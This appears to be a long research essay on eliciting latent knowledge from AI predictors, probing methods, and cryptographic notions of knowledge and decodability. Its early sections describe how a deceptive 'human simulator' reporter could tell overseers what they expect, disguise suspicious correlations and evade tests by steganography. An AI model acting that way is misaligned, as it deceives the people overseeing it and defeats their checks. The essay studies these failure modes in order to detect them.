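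A third proposal is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose plans with some innocent-looking property have a 49 per cent chance of tampering, while people think the chance is 1 per cent. The vault also has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief. The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. A human simulator attributes about half of those to tampering and the rest to real protection. It almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the footage. Across all the plans with this property, its answers therefore make the two events strongly negatively correlated, although they are independent in the predictor's model. A penalty on strange correlations would catch this simulator, but a more elaborate one could learn to disguise them. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to do that with little extra computation, but say their general argument against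 such checks is far from conclusive.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, gave prizes to 32 of them, and made awards totaling $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples published so far, and ARC described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

Some proposals were to detect a human simulator by checking whether its parts would help another model predict human behaviour. This check works against a plain simulator but not against one with deliberately obfuscated workings, which nobody could adapt to any other task. Other proposals were to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by steganography, hiding information in its phrasing or in its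 answers to questions that people can't check.

Several entrants suggested starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to report on it. Training would then make the predictor more powerful in small steps, in the hope that updating an honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. In response, the Alignment Research Center again used the Game of Life as an example. A predictor that tracks cells might begin to track whole gliders as well, and there may be no natural stage between the two methods. The new method needs a new translator, and if adding a simulator is easier, the reporter may remain honest about the cells but tell people what they expect to hear about everything the predictor infers from gliders.

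Much of this depends on the assumption that human simulation is far simpler and faster than direct translation. If it is, a disguised simulator can also be simpler and faster than a direct translator. These arguments don't establish that the gap is this large in real networks, and only tests of trained reporters can show how often it is.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later turned from the resources a reporter needs to the reason its answers are consistent. Both reporters will usually give consistent answers about whether a diamond is in the room after ten minutes and after eleven. The direct translator's answers agree because the predictor's variables for the two times are connected, while the simulator's agree because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes an attempt to locate structure in a model by searching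 for the "reason" for correlations in its output. ARC expected the same ideas to apply to finding strawberries in a model of quantum field theory. This approach could provide the independent account of honesty that a limit on resources lacks, but it needs a precise definition of a reason, which the 2021 report didn't have.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Two years before that report, Paul Christiano tried to avoid deciding which account of a computation's beliefs is right. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he considered all the reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation C and asked for a question-answering system, A, that is better informed than C is under any of them.

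There are many ways to ascribe beliefs. We can put questions to C and take its answers at face value. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, or assume that it is trying to play like a human and infer what it must believe about people. We can also ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then C "knows" that it is prime. (It is prime, so this requires reasoning about what would have happened if arithmetic had been different, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make that precise.)

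The key condition on a reasonable ascription is that it "isn't doing the 'hard work'" itself. Suppose C copies the digits of N, and an ascription procedure factors N and then ascribes to C a belief in the correct value of Y. To be better informed than C under this ascription, A would have to find Y too. But Christiano wants A to be only slightly more powerful than C, and finding Y takes far more computation than copying digits. So if this ascription counted as reasonable, no A of the kind he wants could exist.

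He then has to say what being better informed means. It can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact will usually move some estimates in the wrong direction. Instead he compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a judge. Let E₁ be A's expectations, E₂ the expectations ascribed to C, and E the judge's own. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity Y,

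E[Y | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[Y] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

where Φ is any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. In words, the judge trusts A's estimate of Y whatever else the judge learns about what A and C believe.

Suppose Y is 1 if a plan involves tampering and 0 if it doesn't. A gives tampering a probability of 0.9, and the beliefs ascribed to C give it 0.2. If A dominates, a judge who hears both numbers should settle on 0.9. A judge who moved to 0.7 would be treating C's number as evidence A hadn't accounted for, which would mean A wasn't fully informed about what C had worked out.

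One commenter objected that a computation's outputs don't determine its beliefs, so anyone who ascribes beliefs to it is prescribing them. Christiano can accept much of this, because he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a computation believes. Someone might ascribe to an adding program the belief that addition pleases God. This doesn't make A's task harder, because the program did no work that would make the belief accurate, so the judge has no reason to trust the belief. Only beliefs that are accurate because of C's work are hard for A to match.

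A larger problem is that the equation also requires A to know everything the judge knows. If the judge has just thought of a random number and told nobody, A can't estimate it as well as the judge can, and the equation fails. Christiano considers this dependence on the judge a defect that a better definition might remove. He also leaves "hard work" informal and relies on examples to show which ascriptions of knowledge are reasonable.

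### Knowledge extractors in cryptography

Cryptographers specify more precisely who does the computation. They need to because a person can prove that a secret exists without showing that they know it. In a common kind of identification scheme, each possible public key has a matching private key, so proving that a private key exists doesn't show who holds it.

In his lecture slides *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*, the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell builds up the standard definition in steps. He starts with the idea that a machine knows a secret if it can output it. But the machine may never output the secret, so the definition has to refer to some other procedure that does. If any procedure will do, it might have no connection with the machine. The definition therefore uses an efficient procedure K, called a knowledge extractor, that queries the machine and computes the secret from its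 replies. The secret could still already be built into K. The definition rules this out by requiring the same K to work for every instance of the problem and every machine that can pass the test, since no short program can contain the secrets for all instances.

Let N be the product of two large primes, as in the factor example, and let x be the remainder when w² is divided by N. Finding such a w from x and N is as hard as factoring N. The machine that claims to know w is the prover, and the machine that tests it is the verifier.

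The prover chooses a random r and sends y = r² mod N (the remainder after dividing by N). The verifier then asks at random for either z₀ = r or z₁ = rw mod N. It checks the reply by squaring it mod N, which should give y for z₀ and xy mod N for z₁. A prover that doesn't know w can prepare for one request but not both, so it can pass half the time.

The extractor runs the prover until it has sent y, makes the first request and records z₀. It then rewinds the prover to the moment just after it sent y, makes the other request and records z₁. Now

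(z₁/z₀)² = xy/y = x (mod N)

and so z₁/z₀ is a square root of x. With N = 77, w = 10 and r = 3, the public number x is 23 and the two replies are 3 and 30. Dividing 30 by 3 gives 10, the secret. The extractor has done one division, and if N is large it couldn't have found the answer without the prover.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, gave the definition a quantitative form. Let p(x) be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and let κ(x) be the knowledge error, roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover that doesn't know the secret. When p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor must find a valid secret in an expected number of steps no greater than

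|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x))

where |x| is the length of x and c is a constant. In the square-root example κ is 0.5. The bound is 10|x|ᶜ for a prover that passes 60 per cent of the time, and 100|x|ᶜ for one that passes 51 per cent of the time. Less convincing provers give the extractor less to work with, so it is allowed more work of its own. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, later proposed a version with a strict limit on running time in place of an expected one.

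The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. Bellare and Goldreich disagreed with earlier writers who thought it made no sense to talk about what a machine with unlimited computing power knows. Such a machine can know facts that nobody could deduce even in an astronomically long time, as long as an efficient extractor can obtain them by questioning it. The fourth definition needs this distinction between the computation required to work out a fact and the computation required to extract it from something that has already worked it out.

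Applied to networks, the idea turns the waterfall test into a test of whether a reporter or an ascription does the hard work itself. It does if it would do equally well, within the same budget, without the network. Like algorithmic knowledge, the test needs a family of questions rather than a single yes-or-no fact. Its results also depend on what is computationally hard. If someone found a fast way to factor, an extractor could recover w without help, and every prover would count as knowing it.

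The extractor and the reporter differ in two ways. In the square-root example, anyone can check the extractor's answer by squaring it, but nobody can check a reporter's answer about the diamond this way, and if they could, they wouldn't need a reporter. The extractor also works only with what a prover can demonstrate in conversation. Bellare and Goldreich deliberately denied it access to the prover's private information because they wanted to define the knowledge that a machine demonstrates, which may be less than the knowledge it has. The SmartVault's owner wants to know about tampering that the predictor's behavior has never revealed, so a reporter has to look inside the predictor.

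## How to limit the decoder, and whether it must be findable

An overseer who wants to detect tampering from the predictor's activations needs an efficient decoder, meaning that an accurate decoder must exist, run quickly, and be possible to find. If an accurate linear probe exists, it usually meets the other two conditions, because linear probes are fast and ordinary training usually finds a good one. But if the activations are encrypted, a fast, accurate decoder can exist with the key built in and still be infeasible to find without the key.

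### A fast decoder that nobody can find

RSA in its simplest form uses three numbers. Two are public, the product N of two secret primes and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a message by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder after dividing by N. The third number, a private exponent d, decrypts the result in the same way. With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Raising 31 to the power 7 and taking the remainder gives 4 again. When N has 617 digits, finding d is as hard as factoring N, but a computer that has d can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second.

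Suppose someone encrypts many random messages under one fixed key, and a network copies the encrypted messages into its activations. Let Y be whether the original message was odd or even, and let the predictive family V contain every program that runs in under a second. One of those programs has the decryption key d written into its code and always gets Y right, so H_V(Y|X) is 0 and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum. But as far as anyone publicly knows, a person without d can only guess Y.

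Xu and colleagues' encrypted-message example avoids this problem because their text classifiers can't decrypt anything. Their point about one-way functions assumes that V contains all polynomial-time functions. It is right for multiplying primes but doesn't cover RSA with a single fixed key, because the function that decrypts under that key runs in polynomial time and so belongs to V.

The factor example is different because the factors of one N are no help with the next. There are more than 2^2,000 suitable products of 2,048 bits, so no program could store all the answers. A fast decoder would need a fast general method for factoring, and nobody knows whether one exists. With the fixed key, we can be certain that a fast decoder exists and still have no way to find it.

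### Charging for the decoder's length

One natural fix is to count the information built into the decoder. The description length of a set of labels is the number of bits needed to send them to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the decoder. A decoder that had memorised all the labels would therefore save no bits over sending the labels directly.

Take 10,000 encrypted messages, about half of them odd. A sender with no decoder has to send the labels themselves, which costs 10,000 × log₂ 2 = 10,000 bits. A sender who has the private key can send that instead, for 2,048 bits, plus perhaps 200 bits of instructions for using it. The receiver decrypts the messages and reads off every label, so the total is about 2,250 bits. (A thriftier sender could send one of the two primes, which is half as long.)

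Under this penalty, the built-in key isn't worth sending when there are fewer than about 2,250 labels. With a million labels, the key adds about 0.002 bits per label, so the penalty doesn't exclude it.

We can also look at how the fit improves as the decoder gets longer. Lee, Finn and Ermon, in *Relaxing the Kolmogorov Structure Function for Realistic Computational Constraints*, start from a curve that shows how well the best k-bit description fits some data as k increases. For the encrypted labels, this curve would presumably stay near the level of guessing until k was large enough to hold the key or some equivalent, and then drop to a perfect fit. With no gradual improvement, a search would have nothing to guide it. Nobody can compute the original curve in practice, because that requires searching every possible description, so Lee and colleagues propose a version that takes realistic limits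 on computation into account.

### Charging for what a learner achieves

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, brought description length into probing. They imagine that Alice has both activations and labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they have already agreed on a probe p, the cost is

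−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice has to get it to him somehow.

The variational code sends the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, training produces a narrower distribution β, and the total cost is

KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

where θ stands for weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions needs little precision, so it is cheap to send.

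The online code never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree on a learning procedure and a random seed. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on, the cost is

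t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where θᵢ are the weights learned from the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns from few examples makes this code short.

Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1 per cent of the data, then 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 50 and 100 per cent. For the 10,000 encrypted messages, Alice would use 10 bits to send the first 10 labels. A probe trained on those 10 would predict the next 10 no better than chance, and a probe trained on the first 5,000 would do no better on the last 5,000. The total would stay near 10,000 bits, or go above it if the probes were overconfident.

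The table adds two cases. In one, a network has copied the digits of each N in the factor example. In the other, a network has computed Y and stored it in one of 4,096 yes-or-no activations, the rest of which are unrelated to Y. Specifying that activation takes 12 bits, and a sensible learner can identify it after a few dozen examples.

| Case, with 10,000 labels | Cost of guessing | Shortest code with a fast decoder | Online code |
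|---|---|---|---|
| Messages under one RSA key | 10,000 | At most about 2,250 | About 10,000 |
| Digits of N, a new N each time | 10,000 | About 10,000, as far as anyone publicly knows | About 10,000 |
| Y stored in one activation | 10,000 | Under 100 | Under 100 |

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using each word's part of speech. Their control labels assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. But the online code took 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, the figures were 515,000 and 96,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the lowest layer was higher for the random labels in eight cases, but description length was shorter for the real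 labels in all ten.

The results for untrained networks are less consistent. On most tasks, a trained ELMo gave shorter codes than a copy with random weights above the lowest layer. But for working out whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on the top layer was 56,800 bits for the trained network and 54,300 for the random one. The online code was shorter for the trained network, at 55,000 bits against 65,000. Voita and Titov treat the codes as two estimates of one quantity, and the codes mostly agree.

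The variational and online codes could disagree much more when the labels are encrypted. The shortest code that includes an explicit decoder is at most about 2,250 bits, while the online code is about 10,000. In practice, a researcher estimating either length would probably get about 10,000 bits, because the variational code also depends on training, and training wouldn't find the key.

### Choosing the search before the secret

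The online code excludes the built-in key only because Alice and Bob have to agree on a learner before they know what the key is. If they could pick whichever learner suited the data best, they would pick one with d inside it. The order of the choices can be written out. Let cost(f, k) be the average number of bits that decoder f pays per label when the key is k. Then

average over k of [min over f of cost(f, k)] = 0

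min over f of [average over k of cost(f, k)] ≈ 1

V-information corresponds to the first line, since it uses the best decoder for each key. The second line requires the same decoder to work for every key. That is too strict for neural networks, because two training runs may store the same simple fact along different directions in activation space. No single linear probe could read both, although anyone could train a separate probe for each.

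A better rule fixes a learner A, which sees some labelled examples D_k and then chooses a decoder:

min over A of [average over k of cost(A(D_k), k)]

where A may use only a practical amount of computation. This gives about 1 bit for the encrypted messages and nearly 0 for a fact stored along an unknown direction. It seems to be close to what people mean by a findable decoder, which is one that they could reach by a method chosen without knowing the secret. Its weakness is that somebody has to say what the key or the direction could have been, and a single trained network doesn't come with a list of alternatives.

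### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide description length into a structured part and a random part. They consider programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and also generate datasets, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program, S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is what remains, H_T(X) = E[log₂ (1/P*(X))]. Epiplexity is supposed to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer. A conditional version handles labels given inputs.

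Their result for pseudorandom data is easy to state. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into n bits that no polynomial-time program can tell from coin tosses, except with some tiny advantage ε. For polynomial-time observers,

H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. If a 256-bit seed produces 10,000 bits and ε is negligible, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because an ideal observer has nothing to learn except the seed. The time-bounded entropy is about 9,998 bits at least. The epiplexity is a small constant. Nearly everything in the output counts as noise, which is how it would look to anybody who had to work with it.

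This theorem assumes the program is chosen before the seed, so the program can't contain the seed. The result changes if the key is fixed, because the program can then contain it. One of Finzi and colleagues' proofs uses a model that stores a fixed key in its own program, and the same trick works on the 10,000 encrypted labels. The program with the key takes about 2,250 bits in total and guessing takes 10,000, so P* must be the program with the key or something even shorter. If P* is the program with the key, all 2,250 bits count as structure that a limited observer can extract, although no practical observer could extract any of it.

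Finzi and colleagues criticise V-information for limiting the time a decoder takes to run but not the time it takes to find. Their formal definition has the same gap, since it charges only for a program's length and running time. They come much closer to closing it when they measure epiplexity. There they describe a network by the training run that produced it, and count the computation needed to replay that run. For a network with W weights, trained on D tokens and then evaluated on D′ tokens, the total is roughly

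6WD + 2WD′

operations. With 100 million weights and a billion tokens for each purpose, training takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations and evaluation 2 × 10¹⁷, so three-quarters of the budget goes on finding the model. Encrypted labels would then show about 10,000 bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no affordable training run finds the key.

Their experiments show how the computation needed for a search can increase by degrees. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Language models trained to predict the row 48 steps later quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30 and improved steadily on rule 54, which had the highest epiplexity of the three. In another test, the models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with h of the 32 starting cells missing. They eventually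 reached the best possible score, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were in effect trying all 2^h possibilities, about a thousand for 10 missing cells and a million for 20.

### Functions that are easy to compute and hard to learn

In the late 1980s, in work on the cryptographic limits of learning, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no efficient learner can crack the encrypted labels if RSA is secure.

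Their argument starts from the fact that anyone with the public key can make labelled examples by choosing a message, noting whether it is odd, and encrypting it. Suppose an efficient learner could use such examples to predict the labels of new encrypted messages slightly better than chance. An attacker could then break RSA by generating examples, running the learner and using its predictions, because cryptographers had already proved that a small advantage in predicting this one bit is enough to recover the entire message. The argument holds for any type of model the learner produces and any number of examples it uses, provided that it runs in polynomial time.

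Anyone with d can easily compute the function. Kearns and Valiant showed that if every example also includes some precomputed powers of the encrypted message, very simple devices can compute the label. These include short logical formulas and circuits with a small, fixed number of layers of threshold units, which closely resemble small neural networks. A family V of small networks can therefore contain a perfect decoder that no training method will find. If an auditor's probe fails on such a fact, a larger probe or more labels won't help.

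Real networks probably contain few such functions, because ordinary training is itself a learning procedure that starts from random weights and uses a feasible amount of computation. Somebody else could in principle repeat the training and find the same functions. A network might still contain an unlearnable function if a person had planted it, or if the network had come to use some of its random initial weights as a key, but neither seems likely in ordinary training.

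An auditor can also do more than train probes on labels. To read the predictor's scrambled record of tampering, the auditor could copy the layer that holds the key. Finzi and colleagues allow for this by letting a program take a given model as an extra input that doesn't count toward the program's length. Consider a network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits in all. If the key sits in one unbroken stretch, a program can use about 37 bits to specify where it starts, instead of 2,048 bits to write it out. An auditor with enough time could even try every starting position. Access to the model therefore distinguishes a key the network holds from one that only an outsider holds, at least where the network's mechanism isn't disguised so well that having the weights doesn't help.

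### Whose limits count

So the decoder needs two limits on computation, one for finding it and one for running it. With a fixed key, finding d by factoring N would take an enormous amount of work once, but decrypting each message after that would take almost none.

The budget for running the decoder could come from the network. By the rule of thumb that Finzi and colleagues use, a network performs about two operations per weight for each token. If an 8-billion-weight network reads N one digit at a time, it performs about 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 617 ≈ 10¹³ operations, or 2⁴³. The best published method for factoring large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

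exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, which for a 2,048-bit N is about 2¹¹⁷. These units aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a factor of about 2⁷⁴. On published methods, the network couldn't have factored N while reading it, and a decoder with a similar budget couldn't do so afterwards.

The search budget more naturally belongs to the auditor, who has to find the decoder, so the result depends on who the auditor is. A laboratory with a large computing cluster may find a decoder that a university group can't. The result is a fair description of what each of them can establish, but it would be strange to say that the network knows more when the laboratory examines it.

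Theorists usually avoid these details by allowing any polynomial amount of time. This makes theorems possible and doesn't depend on a particular computer. But it is a poor guide to a single network, because n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial and no machine could run for that many steps even when n is 10. It also leaves open which kind of machine to use, which matters for factoring because a quantum computer could do it in polynomial time, while no known classical algorithm can.

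| Limit on the decoder | Does a network that only copied N know Y? |
|---|---|
| The computation the network used to read N | No, on published methods |
| Everything a well-funded auditor could spend | No, on published methods |
| Polynomial time on an ordinary computer | Nobody knows |
| Polynomial time on a quantum computer | Yes, by Shor's algorithm |

The last row is awkward for anyone who defines "efficient" as efficient on any machine that physics allows. Shor's algorithm is a short, public program, so the decoder exists and anyone can find it, but there is no machine to run it on. If V contains polynomial-time quantum programs, a network that has copied the digits already provides the full bit of usable information about Y, just as it does with no limit on the decoder.

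A larger computation budget can also change which kind of decoder does best. When Finzi and colleagues gave models enough computation to simulate rule 54 one step at a time, the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. The best model was now a short program that ran the rule, rather than one with many learned shortcuts, as it had been at smaller budgets.

### When somebody finds a faster algorithm

Cryptographic results from late 2026 make this problem more than hypothetical. Some changed only what people can prove. In *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, Rousseau (2026) proved in October that a method without random choices can factor N in fewer steps than any fixed root of N, once N is large enough. The previous record was about the fifth root, which for a 2,048-bit number is 2⁴¹⁰ steps. In *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, Faisal (2026) reported that Google's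 AI system Cogentic proved a bound in November of the same general form as the number field sieve's. The previous best proven bound dated from 1992.

Neither proof helps anyone factor a number faster. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quoted Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who noted that Google's papers proved the speed of the existing sieve without relying on unproven assumptions and didn't affect recommended key lengths. A definition of knowledge shouldn't depend on results like these, because the same people can read the same facts as before.

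Anthropic's Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind the newest encryption standards. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, meaning n raised to some power of log n. Running times in this class vary widely. For n = 1,024, with logs in base 2, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰ and n^((log n)²) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. If a network has read a message encrypted this way, decoding the message from the network is therefore no more practical than before. In terms of how running time grows with n, however, which is the measure theorists use, the message has moved from apparently out of reach to only just outside polynomial time.

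On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the undisclosed discovery behind the American agencies' warning was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, but declined to name the algorithms affected (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outsiders' guesses differ. One cryptographer takes the official guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, another widely used kind of encryption, may be broken, while Cloudflare's chief executive points to RSA (Constantin 2026, *Prince*). What is publicly known about factoring therefore hasn't changed, but the public can't assess at least one cryptographic discovery.

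Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reads the guidance as ruling out RSA and suspects that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has known about a weakness in elliptic curves for over a decade. This is speculation, but it makes a good test case. If it were true, the encrypted traffic would have held usable information only for the NSA, and whether a network that had merely stored the traffic knew its contents would have depended on who was trying to decode them.

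Suppose somebody publishes a way to factor a 2,048-bit number on a laptop in an hour, which is about 2⁴⁵ steps. The discovery doesn't change the activations of a network that copied N last year. If it is enough for a fast decoder to exist, the network knew Y all along and people have only now found out. That keeps knowledge stable, but nobody can say what a network knows until mathematicians have settled some of their hardest open questions. If the decoder has to be findable, the network came to know Y on the day of publication, though nothing in it changed. This is less absurd than it sounds, since an undeciphered inscription also becomes readable when somebody works out the script. But a safety standard that looks back at what a system knew would have to use the methods available at the time, or it would fault the system for a discovery nobody had made yet.

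Tightly limiting the computation the decoder may use removes much of the difficulty. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent of what the network used to read N, or about 2³⁷ operations. The network that stored Y in one activation passes both before and after the discovery. The network that copied the digits fails before it, when factoring takes 2¹¹⁷ steps, and still fails afterwards, when it takes 2⁴⁵. That network would pass only if someone found a method about 250 times faster still. Working out Y would then take about 1 per cent of the computation used to read N, and fewer people would object to saying that a network that had read N knew Y.

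## Whether a decoder reads the network's knowledge or supplies its own

A limit on computation can stop a decoder from factoring N, but many facts take so little of it that even a linear probe can work them out on its own. Suppose an overseer trains a probe to detect tampering in the SmartVault, and a ladder appears in every training plan that involves tampering and in no others. The probe can learn to detect ladders and will then do very well on similar plans, whether or not the predictor has inferred what the ladder is for. The overseer will attribute to the predictor a conclusion that the probe learned from the labels.

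The same worry is stronger for reporters, because they are language models that have learned a great deal before they see any activations. Researchers have several ways to check how much of an answer comes from the decoder, most of them developed for probes.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used the language model ELMo and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they used random labels of the kind that Voita and Titov later adopted, with one fixed part of speech for each word. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

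selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

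The more complex probe also often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, where the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural, and that ELMo itself might not have represented the word as a plural name.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task rewards the wrong skill. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible solution is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen. A probe with a good memory therefore gets a low selectivity score even if it solved the real task by reading grammar from the activations. (Their own alternative, the comparison with fastText, turned out to be almost equivalent, according to Belinkov.)

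It is also unclear whether a probe's control score comes from the probe alone, because the probe must identify a word from the activations before it can recall the word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this doubt, since the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent with its second. The layer would make no difference if the score depended only on the probe.

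Random labels for words are easy to make, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design a control for a property of a whole sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

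### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's fixed word vectors and compared it with ELMo's two trained layers.

| Activations given to a linear probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
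| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang argue that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much more the probe relies on it. Hewitt and Liang also cite an experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who gave their probes fewer labelled examples. An untrained network nearly matched the trained ones when labels were plentiful, but fell well behind when they were scarce.

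The simplest baseline is to decode from the raw input. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether it was reading a navigation puzzle or a logical expression. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, the probes were 100 per cent accurate at all 32 layers. This is not evidence about how the model represents space, because the puzzles contain words such as "left" and "forward" while the expressions contain words such as "True" and "and", so a short word list would be enough to sort them. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, even a probe restricted to one random direction in activation space averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy.

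To fix this, they used only the navigation puzzles. A program followed each puzzle's instructions to find where the walker ended up, and the probe had to predict whether the walker finished ahead of or behind the start. Across ten models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 82.5 to 90.4 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

This removes the words that give away the answer, but the probe may still be calculating the end point itself. In eight of the ten models it did best at the very first layer, before most of the model's processing, and subtracting steps back from steps forward may be simple enough for a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues infer that one model, Emu3, represents the end point but fails to use it, because the probe was right 90.4 per cent of the time while the model answered no more than 18 per cent of the puzzles correctly. A probe that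 calculated the end point itself would produce the same gap. Training the probe on simple word counts from each puzzle would help to show whether it does.

Belinkov and two colleagues trained networks on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so learning the property couldn't help. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations, which Belinkov describes as another reason for caution.

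### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a network's score can also hide real knowledge, because it penalises the network for lacking things that the baseline already provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe both at once. If B is the baseline, X the activations and V the predictive family, the usable information in X beyond B is

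I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

Researchers train one probe on B concatenated with X and another on B with zeros in place of X, then compare the probes' losses.

Consider a toy language in which 40 per cent of the words in any text are always nouns, 40 per cent are always verbs, and the remaining 20 per cent are like "love" and equally often either. Let Y be whether a word is a noun or a verb. A network's layer records the answer for the ambiguous words and is blank for the others. A linear probe that can identify each word has these results:

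| What the probe sees | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 bit | 0 |
| The word | 0.2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| The layer | 0.8 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 1.0 bit |

Subtracting the baseline gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, which makes the layer look worse than useless. The conditional measure gives 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is all the information about the answer that the word doesn't provide.

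The two measures differ less in real networks, but the choice between them can still change the conclusion. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional measure gives 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that the words already supply. In RoBERTa, the layers keep information about parts of speech beyond what the words provide to a much greater depth than subtraction indicates. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning made little difference.

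In the factor example, the digits of N provide no usable information about Y, as far as anyone publicly knows, so using them as the baseline doesn't change the earlier results.

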